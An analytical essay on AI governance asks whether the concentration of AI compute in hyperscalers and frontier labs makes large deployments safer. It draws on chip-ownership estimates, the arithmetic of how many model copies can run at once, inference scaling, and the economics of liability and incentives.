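# Compute, incumbents and caution in AI: whether concentrating large deployments in big institutions makes them safer

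## What large AI deployments need, and who has it

Today's AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, and a few institutions own most of those chips. Some people who write about AI find this reassuring. They argue that running AI at large scale takes so much computing power that only large institutions can do it (the *compute step*), and that these institutions have so much to lose that they will favour safety and stability (the *caution step*).

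Both steps appear in one passage of an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that "larger institutions deploying AI at scale will promote security and stability across society". He reasoned that, if similar models are open to all, governments and other large bodies can use their greater computing power to restrain bad actors. As a precedent, he cited Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people who run smaller and cruder ones.

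Zuckerberg's letter accompanied the release of a model that anyone could download, so in his account computing power separates a government from a criminal gang. His claim is weaker than the usual compute step because it allows small actors to deploy AI, as long as large ones can deploy more. Meta had a commercial stake in open release, as Zuckerberg explained, and its policy has since shifted. By August 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), the company was keeping its larger model, Muse Spark, proprietary and using it to train a smaller open series, Glimmer.

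Either step can fail while the other holds. The compute step fails if a small group can steal or download a capable model and run enough copies to do grave damage, however careful the large institutions are. If computing power stays scarce but its holders cut corners to beat one another, the caution step fails. This is arguably the worse case, because the same scarcity keeps outsiders from responding. Figures on chip ownership bear only on the compute step, since a company's share of the world's chips doesn't show how carefully it acts.

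### Training, inference and copies

*Compute* is the computing power that AI systems use, supplied mostly by chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use it for *training* and *inference*. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task.

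Training produces a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and Zuckerberg remarked that leading models "fit on a thumb drive". But each running copy takes up chip memory and processing time. The number of copies that can run at once, from one on a single server to a million across many data centres, therefore depends on the available hardware, the size of the model and the speed its users want. A cloud company will get far more work out of the file in a day than a student with the identical file. *Deployment at scale* means running very many copies at once, for customers or for the operator's own purposes.

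Much the same chips can be used to train AI models and to run them for users, which is called inference. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025 and half for inference. In 2024, research and training took more than half. A company with many training chips can therefore shift them to inference to support a large deployment.

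A plain count of chips would mislead, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts convert fleets into *H100-equivalents* (H100e) instead. The reference chip is the Nvidia H100, which was, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is simple:

capacity in H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

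An H100 chip can in theory perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and this low-precision arithmetic suits AI. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

H100e doesn't account for memory or for how fast chips exchange data, which also affect real performance and matter more for inference than for training. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold while compute in H100e grew 2.6-fold. H100e figures are therefore reasonable for comparing who has more compute, but they are a poor guide to how fast deployments can grow.

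### Who owns the chips

Five American companies, known as *hyperscalers* for the size of their data centres, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of those come from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers. Much of the rest probably belongs to younger cloud companies that specialise in AI, the largest of which is CoreWeave.

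These numbers are estimates, not counts from a public register of AI chips. Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and the hyperscalers' capital spending. The best evidence is Nvidia's disclosure to investors that its four or five biggest customers have brought in about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024. The shares could be off by several points, though hardly by enough to put the five companies below half. It is less clear whether their share will keep rising, because Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

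That ownership series ends in December 2025, and chipmakers have sold many more chips since. The computing power of the chips they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter's shipments and equal to two-fifths of the computing power Google owned in December 2025. Some of those TPUs may not go to Google, since Broadcom planned to sell them directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

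According to newer figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The 5 per cent that Chinese companies own excludes smuggled chips, which may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate raises the Chinese-owned share to 8 or 9 per cent. Neither the 10 per cent nor the 5 per cent includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

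### Who uses them

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but those companies also need them for advertising systems and, in Google's case, for cloud customers. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability) were using at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

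| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented |
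| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The evidence behind the rows differs in quality. The OpenAI estimate is based on the electrical capacity the company disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as that capacity came online. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a close figure, 1.64 million H100e. The main source for Anthropic is a memo about its capacity that OpenAI, a rival, sent to its own investors, and Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that it may be biased. The DeepMind and Meta figures depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips. The ranges are wide enough that OpenAI may not be ahead of DeepMind, though SpaceXAI's fifth place is more certain.

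The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the number in operation at about 16 million if installation lags sales by one quarter and about 12 million if it lags by two. The five developers' share is 38 per cent with the shorter lag and about half with the longer one. Epoch AI itself concluded, from slightly earlier estimates, that the five probably used less than half.

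The rest of the world's AI compute probably went to systems that select posts and advertisements, to models for images, biology and robotics, to smaller developers of language models, and to people running models they had downloaded. Many of the organisations and people behind these uses rent their compute from the same hyperscalers. This complicates the compute step, because those who rent don't need their own data centre, only money and a cloud company willing to serve them.

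The leading developers' share is growing, however. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of working compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the pair start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. This is not a forecast, since limits on chip production would constrain the two companies well before the five years were up.

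### Cloud owners, developers and states

In this debate, an *incumbent* is an institution that already has a large amount of compute, many customers or considerable political power, and the word covers institutions with little in common.

Cloud owners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google control the machines and decide who can rent them. They also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. The developer may then have no say over the hardware that runs its model, so it can be unclear which of the two companies is responsible for a deployment.

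OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were newcomers that grew large quickly on rented chips. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Neither company has had the decades in which old institutions acquire whatever habits of caution they have. They also rely on competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, which trains rival models, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor.

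States also have power over compute because they can decide who may buy it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that chip production had become the binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, and that this scarcity gives the US government more leverage over where each chip goes (CNAS 2026). The smuggling estimates suggest that evasion of the controls weakens this leverage. States may also deploy AI themselves, and Zuckerberg named governments alongside companies when he wrote of institutions that would keep bad actors in check.

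### Two meanings of stability

The benefit claimed in the caution step is stability, which has two easily confused meanings. It can mean avoiding catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of power grids or an AI system beyond human control, or it can mean that those who hold wealth and power today keep them.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg plainly used safety to mean the absence of catastrophe. He distinguished this more sharply from the security of powerful institutions in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He still expected defenders to get more out of the same models because they would have more compute, and he wanted them to keep that advantage. But he rejected the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power, and argued for spreading advanced AI as widely as possible. On that view, society should be safe from disaster while the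 positions of large companies and governments stay open to challenge. These two aims are in tension, because the defenders' advantage in compute is itself a position of power.

Events can also increase one kind of stability while reducing the other. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash in the AI industry, like past railway busts, could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. This would be unstable for investors but would strengthen the biggest incumbents. Anthropic's rise, by contrast, upset the order of the industry within three years without any catastrophe.

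The argument that incumbents will be cautious works only if they want to avoid catastrophe itself. Incumbents clearly want to keep their positions, which makes them careful about disasters that would make them lose those positions. That motive gives them much less reason to avoid disasters that mainly harm other people, and a company that fears losing its position may accept a greater risk of catastrophe to keep it.

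## The case that compute keeps large deployments in few hands

The case for the compute step starts from an identity that holds for any model on any chip:

copies running at once = inference compute ÷ compute per copy

Compute per copy is the amount of hardware one copy of a model needs to run at an acceptable speed. To run more copies, an operator needs more hardware or a model that uses less of it.

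### What a million dollars rents

Suppose a small group has a capable model and $1 million to run it for a year. In late November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, renting one chip for a year costs about $25,800, so the group can rent about 39.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the half of OpenAI's fleet that ran inference at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, some 22,500 times what the group can rent. To match it, the group would have to spend about $22.5 billion a year and find enough chips to rent.

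The ratio of 22,500 is the same however much compute each copy uses, provided that both sides run the same model in the same way. If one copy fills an H100, the group runs 39 copies and OpenAI runs 870,000. If ten copies fit on each chip, the numbers are 390 and 8.7 million. Software that fits more copies on a chip therefore raises both numbers without changing the ratio.

These figures are rough. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 an hour from an index of actual rentals and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. The ratio would be about 21,000 at the first price and 27,000 at the second. Uncertainty about OpenAI's fleet affects the ratio about as much. The comparison also combines a 2026 price with a 2025 fleet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025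 total. Its lead over the group had therefore probably grown by November.

The ratio depends heavily on how much the challenger can spend. With $1 billion instead of $1 million, the challenger could rent about 39,000 H100s at the same price, or one for every 22 of OpenAI's. Many companies and governments could raise that much. Cost is therefore a much greater barrier to a criminal gang or a university laboratory than to a large bank or a mid-sized state.

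A small group can also narrow the gap by choosing a model that needs less compute per copy. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) applies the same identity to the whole world. It uses expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, agents running around the clock would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, agents on the same chips would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

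A chip can therefore run roughly 11 to 57 times as many copies of the model that needs less compute. If the group ran that model while OpenAI ran only the most capable models, the ratio would fall from 22,500 to roughly 400 to 2,000. However, Li and Bye's figures measure hours worked, not the quality of the work. OpenAI could also run a less compute-intensive model of its own on any task where one would be good enough, which would restore the full ratio.

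Compute per copy also depends on how fast each copy has to work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding sessions to find how many agents a computer system can run at once before they become too slow for users. It reports the result as agents per megawatt, because electricity increasingly limits AI capacity. An operator can run more agents by letting each one work more slowly, but large operators can do this as easily as small ones.

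Measuring compute in H100e probably understates the large operator's advantage. By Li's figures, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while H100e grew 2.6-fold, so the raw computing power per agent fell by about 43 per cent.

Newer chips account for most of that improvement, so operators with old chips missed much of it. At the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's computing power came from Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that followed the H100's. The small group could rent Blackwell chips too, but at the November price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, its $1 million would cover only about 12 for a year.

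### Why falling costs do not close the gap

AI gets cheaper every year, which might seem to let more developers run large deployments. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how falling costs affect large and small developers. The model covers training, which comes before deployment.

A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations, *b*, that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance, *p*, those operations produce:

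b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a capability once its performance passes some threshold. They use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word in a text. A capability is something a model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program.

Both functions improve over time. The computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these trends cut the cost of a given performance about 3.6-fold each year. The prices Pilz and colleagues collected fit that rate quite well. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language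 model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Chips have kept improving at a similar pace since then. Epoch AI (2026) found that the performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by an average of 49 per cent a year since 2023.

The improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also increases the performance that a fixed budget buys, which they call the *performance effect*. Small developers can therefore catch up with where the leaders used to be, but the leaders advance too.

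Suppose the cost of training a model to any given level of performance falls threefold each year. A leader spends $270 million on a training run, and a small developer spends $10 million, 1/27 as much. In year 0, training a model with some useful capability X costs $270 million.

| Year | Cost of a model with X | Year-0 cost of the model the leader can train | Year-0 cost of the model the small developer can train |
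|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $270 million | $270 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $90 million | $810 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $2.43 billion | $90 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $7.29 billion | $270 million |

The small developer gets X in year 3. By then the leader, on an unchanged budget, can train a model that would have cost $7.29 billion in year 0, and the small developer can't train one like it until year 6. People who worry about the spread of dangerous capabilities focus on the falling cost of X, while supporters of the compute step focus on how much the leader has advanced in the meantime.

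The toy case also shows a weakness in the argument, because the leader's delay over its rivals grows slowly with its budget. The delay in years equals the logarithm of the budget ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall in cost, so faster technical progress shortens it. If costs fall threefold each year, a leader that multiplies its budget by ten gains only about two more years, and even a developer with a thousand times its rival's budget would be just over six years ahead.

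Once the small developer has X, the copies calculation still applies. Running a model gets cheaper too. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. The small developer can therefore run more copies of X each year, but so can the leader, so the small developer gets X later and still runs fewer copies because it has fewer chips.

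### The model's assumptions and its exceptions

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each developer can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax each assumption.

When Pilz and colleagues wrote, large developers were doubling their spending on training compute every two years. If the leader in the toy case did the same instead of keeping its budget constant, it would spend about $764 million in year 3, 76 times the small developer's budget, and its lead would grow from three years to almost four.

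Leading developers also benefit more from technical progress than others do. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders had to rediscover its methods or hire people who knew them. Google, Amazon and Meta design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and at lower cost than outside customers.

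The third assumption matters most, because dropping it helps everyone but the leader. Small actors can use a leader's model without training one. Many pay for access through an API, which lets them send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. The developer can then charge them, watch for misuse and cut them off. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, or a thief steals them, the developer permanently loses that control. A small actor that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training and waits only as long as open models lag behind the frontier.

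At that point the case for the compute step depends only on the compute needed for inference, as it does in Zuckerberg's letter. The group with $1 million gets its model free but still has only 39 chips to run it on.

Pilz and colleagues also name some exceptions to the leaders' advantage. The most important is a *performance ceiling*, beyond which improvement makes no practical difference. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. If a task requires no more than capability X, the leader gains nothing on that task from its $7.29 billion model, and the small developer has caught up by year 3. Sharply diminishing returns have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large developer at a ceiling can still run more copies, or faster ones, which helps on tasks where quantity matters. The extra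 copies or speed may not help against harms that need little compute.

Other exceptions favour the leaders. In stock trading or a lawsuit the aim is to beat an opponent, so a slightly better model can bring a disproportionate share of the rewards. Leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage. Google, for instance, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival.

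### When better answers take more compute

Since 2024, operators have increasingly been able to choose how much compute each copy of a model uses, which the copies calculation treats as fixed by the model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI showed that the model's scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more inference compute on each question.

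Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, worked out what this means for who can deploy AI. He had published an earlier version of the argument as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), so the two works amount to one line of reasoning, with some revisions. Ord drew on research suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can improve results as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The earlier essay turned this into a rule of thumb:

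effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and runs with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs about as well as one that took nearly 10²⁷. Ord cautioned that many methods of using extra inference compute stop helping beyond a certain point, though OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

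Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord calculated that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed.

Using more inference per copy hurts small operators most because it can leave them unable to run even one copy full time, although the ratio between large and small operators stays the same. Suppose one copy fills one H100 in ordinary use. If each copy used 100 times more inference, OpenAI's 870,000 H100e would support 8,700 copies. The group with $1 million would go from 39 copies to less than half of one, enough to run a single copy for under five months of the year.

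Richer customers also get better answers from the same model. Ord noted that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference, whereas users had previously paid similar prices for similar quality. A chip shortage would widen this gap. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models for those willing to pay, while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. Epoch AI does not expect ordinary users to end up with less capable models than they had before, because small models soon match the previous frontier.

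High running costs can restrain large operators too. Ord argued that the first AI systems able to do a job as well as a person might cost more to run than the person is paid. Their developers would then have little reason to run them in large numbers, and governments and safety researchers might have time to study them before they were widely deployed.

Ord's argument is the strongest reply to the objection that theft or open release could put large deployments in more hands. If running a model costs far more than training it, someone who steals it or downloads its open weights avoids only the smaller expense, and must still pay for the compute to use it at scale. Ord concluded in October 2025 that heavier inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of stolen models and the risks of open ones.

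The word "somewhat" is a change from the February version, and Ord gave a good reason for it. Some dangerous projects need a few excellent answers rather than a large deployment. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon could use a lot of inference on a handful of questions, and a weaker model might then be good enough. In the running example, the group could use all 39 of its chips on one problem. So although heavy inference makes it harder for small actors to do many things at once, it can let them do a single difficult task.

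Ord thought that high inference costs might also make it easier for smaller firms to enter the market. Software companies pay most of their costs before the first sale, so they benefit from winning as many customers as possible, and a few firms tend to dominate. If much of the cost of AI comes with each answer instead, size brings less of an advantage. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many sites, which makes it harder for governments to control AI by watching the largest data centres. More companies could then sell AI services, but large deployments would remain expensive for all of them, and a small group still could not run a million copies.

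### Extra inference in service and in training

Ord's argument about copies applies when operators use extra inference to serve requests. Developers can also use the extra inference as part of training, which has quite different effects on who can deploy.

In the method Ord describes, a developer lets a model think for a long time about many problems, then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves, and the developers trained it to predict the search's choices. After 40 days, it reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, its rating was 3,055,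 which is still a professional level.

This use of inference raises the cost of creating a model while keeping each copy cheap to run. It helps large developers as long as they keep the parameters to themselves. If the parameters leak, anyone who obtains them gets the benefit of that computing and can run the model cheaply. Extra inference while the model is serving users is a more durable barrier, because everyone who runs the model has to pay for it every time.

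Developers use both methods, and the balance between them is uncertain. Epoch AI's even split of OpenAI's compute doesn't show that balance, because the half for research and training includes any inference done during training. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training in which the model generates many attempts) as on pre-training. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any developer succeed in using repeated cycles like AlphaGo Zero's to train language models. He thought such a success could greatly speed up progress, and that outsiders might not know about it because a company could improve its best model for some time before releasing anything.

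### Revenue and long contracts

Large budgets also tend to grow. Customers pay a developer for inference, and the developer spends that revenue, and the investment it attracts, on more chips. It uses those chips to serve more customers and train a better model, which brings in more revenue.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its quarterly spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to about $6 billion in the second, then reached nearly $10 billion in the third. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Compute and infrastructure therefore cost it well over half of its revenue that quarter.

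The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that sum would last more than 22 years, so the commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to spend far more each year. In April 2026, the company signed large expansions with Amazon and Google that will add capacity over several years, and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

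Contracts of this kind make it harder for others to enter, because chipmakers can't quickly increase production. When a cloud company promises its next data centre to Anthropic, a newcomer has to look elsewhere or wait, and may have to rely on short-term rentals. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic itself made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A smaller developer with no long contracts would have fewer ways to avoid such prices, and suppliers presumably prefer to sign them with customers whose revenue suggests they can pay.

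Anthropic's history weakens the argument. The company became one of the largest users of compute within three years by renting from incumbents with money from investors and customers. The barrier is raising capital, which a newcomer with a good enough model may be able to do. It would also find compute to bid for, since the five leading developers probably still used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

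The cycle of revenue and compute could also break. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made through 2027 would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of them served paying customers at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster, there could be a glut of compute. Companies with long contracts would then have to pay for chips they can't use profitably, while newcomers could rent them cheaply.

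A glut would help a mid-sized challenger much more than a small one. If chip rents halved, a company with $1 billion could rent about 77,000 H100s for a year and run one copy for every 11 that OpenAI could run on its 2025 inference fleet, while the group with $1 million could rent only about 77 chips.

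## The case that large institutions favour safety and stability

The caution step is the claim that if large deployments stay with a few institutions, those institutions will run them carefully. Few writers assert this without conditions. Zuckerberg came close in his 2024 letter but didn't explain why size should make an institution careful. Other writers have given reasons, usually while describing a view they only partly share.

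Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, studied the market for large models that companies adapt to many uses. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They also argued that competing developers may skimp on safety research and hurry to build dangerous capabilities. In that case, they wrote, a monopoly held by a "responsible AGI developer" would be better than "breakneck competition", because society would have more time to understand AI and regulate it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do every cognitive task people can.)

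That argument depends on the monopolist being responsible, and Vipra and Korinek had doubts about this. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published statements in early 2023 that gave priority to safety. Vipra and Korinek reasoned that anyone who found the statements credible should want those companies to stay ahead. But they pointed out that the profit motive worked against the companies' stated goals, and that investments from Microsoft and Google might dilute those goals. They also thought that monopoly profits could pay for faster progress towards dangerous models. They recommended keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading developers like public utilities.

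A more optimistic view is that the market will provide safety, because as AI takes on more critical work, the people who deploy it will pay for whatever level of safety the work requires. The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* finds "some truth" in this view but warns that markets and other institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives qualified support to concentration, with a formal model in which consolidating the industry can improve welfare in some environments.

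Some reasons to expect caution depend on how much an institution owns, and others on how much profit it makes or how few institutions there are. A company can be huge and make a loss, and an industry of five small firms has few decision-makers, so one reason may hold where another fails.

### Assets at risk

A company that harms people may have to compensate them, but it can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows for safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because the loss is the same either way. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a firm that has to pay for any harm it causes and cares only about its expected costs. It will buy a precaution if

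cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Suppose an AI system could cause $10 billion of harm, and a precaution would cut the probability of that harm by one percentage point. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $100 million, so it is worthwhile for society if it costs less than that.

| Firm's assets | Most it would pay for the precaution |
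|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million |

The smallest firm would turn down a $2 million precaution that spares other people $100 million of expected harm. Firms worth $10 billion and $1 trillion would both buy it, and would pay up to the same amount for it. Once a firm's assets cover the harm, being larger doesn't make it more careful. Liability is therefore a reason to prefer firms with enough assets to cover the harm, but a severe enough harm would exceed any firm's assets.

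Shavell proved a more general version, in which a firm can choose any level of care. If *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *ℓ* the harm and *y* the firm's assets, society does best when *x* + *p(x)ℓ* is as small as possible. But if *y* is less than *ℓ*, a firm that considers only its own expected costs will minimise *x* + *p(x)y* instead. Shavell showed that firms with very few assets take no care, and that beyond that point care rises with assets.

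Assets also affect whether a firm takes on a risky activity. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, if releasing a model carries a 3 per cent chance of $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $300 million. A firm with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it counts only $3 million of the expected harm and will release the model for any profit above $3 million. A firm with $10 billion or more will hold back unless it expects to make at least $300 million.

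These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the other main rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence gives smaller firms a stronger reason to be careful, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the risk of the $10 billion harm from 3 per cent to 2. Under strict liability, buying it makes sense only for a firm with more than $5 billion in assets. Under negligence, if the law requires the precaution, $1.7 billion is enough, because the firm avoids the whole 3 per cent chance of losing its assets. Shavell treated care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's assets, but according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002), which rule produces more care depends on whether care costs money.

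Negligence does less to limit how much even large firms deploy. A firm that buys the $50 million precaution still leaves the public with $200 million of expected harm, but it will never have to pay for that harm, so it has no financial reason to hold back the release. Courts also need a standard of care to apply. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that it was unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system injured the public. They added that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on any one company, and that future generations can't sue.

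Small firms could in principle make up for having few assets by buying liability insurance, but Shavell explained why they often won't. Someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The law can make insurance compulsory, and small firms will then take proper care if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care. AI developers would probably be difficult to insure well, because it is harder for outsiders to check that a company has tested a model properly than that it has bought safety equipment.

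Governments could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, and the caution step in effect relies on the price of compute to screen firms in the same way. Even when the law sets such a requirement deliberately, it may shut out firms that ought to take part, as Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. His earlier paper gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected losses are only $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets excludes owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. The price of compute is an even worse filter because it shows what a company can spend, and a developer that rents its chips with investors' money can run an enormous deployment while owning little that a court could seize.

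Courts can sometimes hold another party liable for harm a firm caused. Shavell listed the liability of employers for their employees, and of parent companies for their subsidiaries, as ways to make richer parties' assets available to pay for harm. Such liability reduces risk only if the richer party can control what the poorer one does. A cloud owner that can cut off a developer's access to chips might have that control, and making it liable would give it a reason to check what its customers are running. Without such a rule, the wealth of Amazon or Google does not make the companies that rent from them more careful.

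### A share in the whole economy

Large institutions may also want to avoid disasters for which no court would hold them liable, since a disaster that shrinks the economy shrinks their income too. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of government. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why many people living under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang in 1920s China preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, although he taxed them heavily. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, but a "stationary bandit" who expects to tax the same people every year gains from keeping the peace, because they then produce more to tax.

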